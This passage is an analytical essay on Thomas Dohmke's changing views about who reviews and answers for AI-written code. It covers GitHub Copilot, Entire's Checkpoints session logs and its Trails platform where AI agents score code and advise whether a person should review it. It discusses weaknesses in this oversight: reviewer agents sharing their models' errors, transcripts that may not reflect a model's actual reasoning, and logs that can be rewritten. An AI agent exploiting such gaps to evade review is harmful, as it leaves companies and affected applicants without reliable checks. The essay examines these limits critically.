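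That reply is a stronger argument against a ban than against the laws California and New York passed. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. GitHub had asked for evidence of harm before any restrictions, and much of that evidence is held by the companies that must now publish their safety frameworks under these laws.

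## Who did he think should answer for code written by AI?

Dohmke has said a lot about who should check AI-written code, less about who should answer for it inside a company, and almost nothing about who should pay when it causes harm. In 2024 he said a person had to approve AI-written code before it was merged. By October 2026 he was selling a platform on which AI agents do much of the reviewing, and each team chooses whether a person must also approve the result.

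Reviewing code, answering for its failures and bearing legal liability are separate responsibilities. Suppose a company that sells hiring software tells a coding agent to remove duplicate applications, and the agent writes code that deletes one of any two applications with the same surname and address. If two siblings who live together applied for the same job, one of their applications would be deleted. A reviewer might catch this before the merge. If nobody does, someone at the company has to explain the failure, fix it and prevent another. The employers who bought the software may also want compensation, which is a question of legal liability.

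### Approval by a person

In August 2024 Dohmke told Patel, on The Verge's podcast Decoder, that a person must approve what is merged. He did not expect companies to accept the security risk of letting AI systems merge and deploy code alone any time soon. He said professional developers would still have to know code and its security vulnerabilities, and would use plain language to get the routine parts written faster. He also pointed out that human language, unlike code, is not deterministic, since two people can say the same thing and mean different things. That is a good reason for review, because an instruction like "Remove duplicate applications" has several meanings and somebody has to check which one the agent chose.

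Copilot then had more than 1.8 million paid users and had accounted for 40% of GitHub's revenue growth over the previous year. Human approval suited the product because Copilot mostly made suggestions to developers as they worked, so a company could buy it without changing who approved its software.

Approval could be quick. When GitHub employees needed access to a program such as Salesforce, they submitted a pull request to change a file of usernames, and Dohmke often approved these requests on his phone. That works for a one-line change to a list, but an agent can write thousands of lines in a session.

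By May 2025 GitHub had an agent that could work on a task in the background and open a pull request with the result. Copilot had 15 million users, and Dohmke was defending its lead over newer rivals such as Cursor. In Every's *GitHub's CEO on Getting 15 Million Developers to Trust AI* (2025), he welcomed people without technical knowledge using AI to build small programs for themselves. But he said that if "software is your business, you've gotta understand what the code does", or the business would have security vulnerabilities and faults. At VivaTech the next month, he said that start-ups could not scale without experienced developers.

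GitHub's agent also logged its actions so that a team could trace what had gone wrong. The publication Every concluded that this made Copilot as "accountable" as a colleague, which is too generous, because a manager can also question a colleague, retrain them or take them off the project.

In *Developers, Reinvented*, an essay from August 2025, Dohmke described interviews with developers who worked with AI agents. He wrote that they rarely named time saved as the main benefit and talked instead about "increasing ambition". He wanted companies to measure success by ambition too. But if developers use the time they save to attempt more, they also produce more code that somebody has to check.

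### Checkpoints

When he launched Entire in February 2026, Dohmke wrote that agents were producing code "faster than any human can reasonably understand". That claim is hard to reconcile with what he told Every nine months earlier. If he was right both times, many software businesses were already failing to do something he considered essential.

His incentives had changed as well. Axios' *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup* (2026) reported that Entire's seed round valued the company at $300 million and included M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Dohmke had good reason at GitHub to reassure companies that their developers were still in control, but at Entire he needed to persuade them that their way of reviewing code no longer worked. He may well be right, though the claim was also part of how he sold his company's product.

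Entire's first product, Checkpoints, keeps a record of how an agent produced each piece of code. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, explains the design for the company, and the developer Danjou examined the source code. It works as follows:

1. A developer installs a free program and switches it on for a repository. The program adds hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at certain moments. Some follow the agent's session, and others run when the developer commits a change, that is, saves it to the project's history.
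2. While the agent works, the program stores temporary checkpoints outside the project's normal history. The developer can use them to return to an earlier point in the session.
3. When the developer commits the code, the program writes a permanent record. It contains the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, the tools it used, the files it changed and the amount of text the model processed. It also shows which lines came from the agent and which the developer edited.
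4. The program adds an identifier to the commit message, so that a colleague can go from a change to the session that produced it. The link usually survives if developers later combine or reorder their commits.
5. When the developer uploads the code to a shared server, the record goes with it.

At the hiring company, a reviewer could open this record and see that the developer asked the agent only to remove duplicates, and that the agent decided to find them by matching surnames and addresses. The changed code alone would show the matching rule, but not whether the developer or the agent chose it.

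Techstackups tested Checkpoints by building a project from scratch with Anthropic's Claude Code. Checkpoints recorded the agent's reasoning well, but going back to an earlier point was harder than Entire's documentation suggested.

Dohmke called the record a "complete, append-only audit log", meaning that the program adds entries and does not alter old ones. At launch, the program stored the log on a separate branch of the repository. Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, lets anyone with the right permission rewrite a branch unless the team protects it. A company that wants to use the log as evidence would therefore have to control who can change it.

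The log can also expose information. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Entire öffnet Forge* that anyone who can read the repository can read the prompts. Entire removes passwords and similar secrets before saving the record, but calls this only a safety net. Teams whose code is public can keep the records in a separate private repository.

Dohmke went further in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* (July 2026), where he called session logs "the most important artifact in software development" and argued that they would help people verify code and review it much faster. He also wrote that developers would need "deeper engineering judgment than ever before". So he still wanted people to exercise judgement, but they would no longer start with the code. Scarlett calls this a move from code review to "intent review", in which the reviewer reads the prompt and the main decisions first,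 then chooses which parts of the code need a closer look.

### Trails

The amount of code gives Dohmke's argument some force. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026) says GitHub reported in August 2026 that monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) gives 7.38 billion for September. The jump is so large that the two figures may not count the same thing, but both are far more than people could review closely. Smith also cites the analyst Mitch Ashley, who warns that agents are creating "verification debt", a backlog of code that still needs proper checking.

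On 26 October 2026, Entire opened its own code-hosting platform, which replaces the pull request with a feature called Trails. In his launch post, as Cornelißen summarises it, Dohmke argued that when coding agents and reviewing agents comment on each other's work, the discussion under a pull request becomes a log that only agents read, and the person who has to decide on the merge can't find anything useful in it.

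Trails puts scores at the top instead. Each time someone uploads a new version of a change, several AI agents review it independently, and each gives a score with reasons. The page shows the current scores and those from the previous five rounds, so a developer can see whether they are settling. The agents also list problems by severity. Entire's home page, *The Git forge for agents*, shows an invented example in which a missing access check would let any signed-in user read other teams' discussions. The team is supposed to fix each problem, or dismiss it with a reason, before merging.

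Each repository has its own conditions for a merge, which Entire calls gates. A team can require that no problems remain open, that automated tests pass or that a person approves. Entire says developers can merge "without reading every line" (Bishop, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*).

People still have a role in this process. The sample change on Entire's home page was approved by a named developer, Daniel Adams. Entire lets its customers decide what is worth building, and people choose the review agents and the gates. But while Dohmke treated human approval as a general rule in 2024, a team can now require it for every change or leave it out.

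Entire uses three scores in many of its repositories: "Security", "Slop" (a term for careless AI output) and "Human Review Required". The third matters most for Dohmke's position, because an agent now advises when a person needs to check the code. This saves time if the agent can identify risky changes. But an agent that does not flag matching surnames and addresses as a problem will probably not recommend that a person check it either.

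Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Entire runs its reviewers on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many developers also use to write code. A model that misinterprets an instruction when writing code could easily misinterpret it again when reviewing that code. Independent agents can catch each other's random errors but are less likely to catch errors their models share.

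Entire has a financial interest here too. Hosting and Trails are free during the preview, but after an initial $100 credit, customers pay for the text that the review agents process. A company therefore pays Entire more when agents review more of its code, and nothing when its own staff review it. Entire's most prominent performance claim is that its servers accept uploads up to 89 times faster than GitHub's, based on its own measurements with an open source tool. Buyers would learn more from the number of serious faults the review agents miss, and how many of those an experienced developer would have caught.

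Hutchison (2026), in *The Agent That Never Merges*, describes a system at his company, Vycari, that sorts requests, plans the work and writes the code overnight, then stops at a pull request. This is close to what Dohmke recommended in 2024, and it shows that a company can let agents do most of the work and still leave merging to a person. The drawback is that someone has to review the waiting pull requests in the morning.

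### Can a record replace understanding?

The case for records is that code alone often doesn't show why it was written that way. A developer who finds the surname rule a year later cannot tell from the code whether the company wanted it, an agent guessed it or a customer asked for it, but can find out in minutes from the session record. Scarlett argues that after an outage, "the agent wrote it that way" is not a root cause. Human reviewers have always relied on the author's explanation as well as the code, and few work out every line of a large change themselves. Agents may leave a fuller record than people, who rarely write down each option they rejected.

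However, knowing why an agent wrote something does not tell a reviewer whether it works. In Dolezal's example, an agent changes how a service retries failed requests. A reviewer can learn from the instructions and test results why the agent changed the limit, but someone still has to decide whether the change meets the goal. A clear transcript may even make a bad change more convincing. The agent at the hiring company could give a sensible account of its rule, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept it without thinking of siblings.

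The transcript may also be incomplete, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led it to an answer. The record of commands and changed files is more reliable for this purpose, because the program captures them as they happen.

Dohmke's criticism of pull requests also applies to his own session records. Long sessions produce long transcripts, and a team with dozens of agents will produce more of them than anyone can read. Another agent would probably summarise them, and Entire already offers tools that let agents consult past sessions. People would then rely on one agent's summary of another agent's explanation.

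Records supplement review well and are very useful for investigating failures. They can replace a close reading of the code where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as a badly aligned table on an internal page. But someone needs to understand what the code does when it implements the rule that decides which applications an employer sees. Dohmke's standard from May 2025 still seems right for such cases, and Trails lets a team apply it by requiring human approval, though it cannot ensure that the person who approves the change understands it.

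### Answering for failures

Dohmke told Patel that every project at GitHub should have a "directly responsible individual", one person who runs it and either makes the decisions or brings them to the leadership. He did not develop this idea for AI, but if it were applied to coding agents, a named employee would answer for the duplicate rule even if no person wrote or read it. Checkpoints would help that employee trace the fault, but the company would still have to choose the employee and give them the authority to block a merge.

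European law will require something similar of the hiring company. Article 17 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and procedures for testing and controlling the design. It does not require anyone to read every line. The Act's separate human oversight requirement covers people who supervise the finished system in use, so a recruiter who checks the software's rankings does not make up for a developer who never checked its code.

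Dohmke has said little about legal liability beyond the principle from his Brussels speech that duties should fall on those who ship products. That speech was about compliance with the AI Act, not compensation, which is partly covered by the Product Liability Directive. Still, under his principle, the hiring company is responsible for the duplicate rule because it sold the software, whether an employee or an agent wrote the rule.

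The principle is less clear about Entire, which also ships a product. Suppose its agents gave the duplicate rule good scores and advised that no person needed to review it. The hiring company would have made the final decision, but on the advice of a service it paid for. Dohmke does not seem to have said whether Entire should bear any of the loss. In a dispute, the session record could help either side. It might show that the company gave careful instructions, or that nobody there opened the code before merging it.
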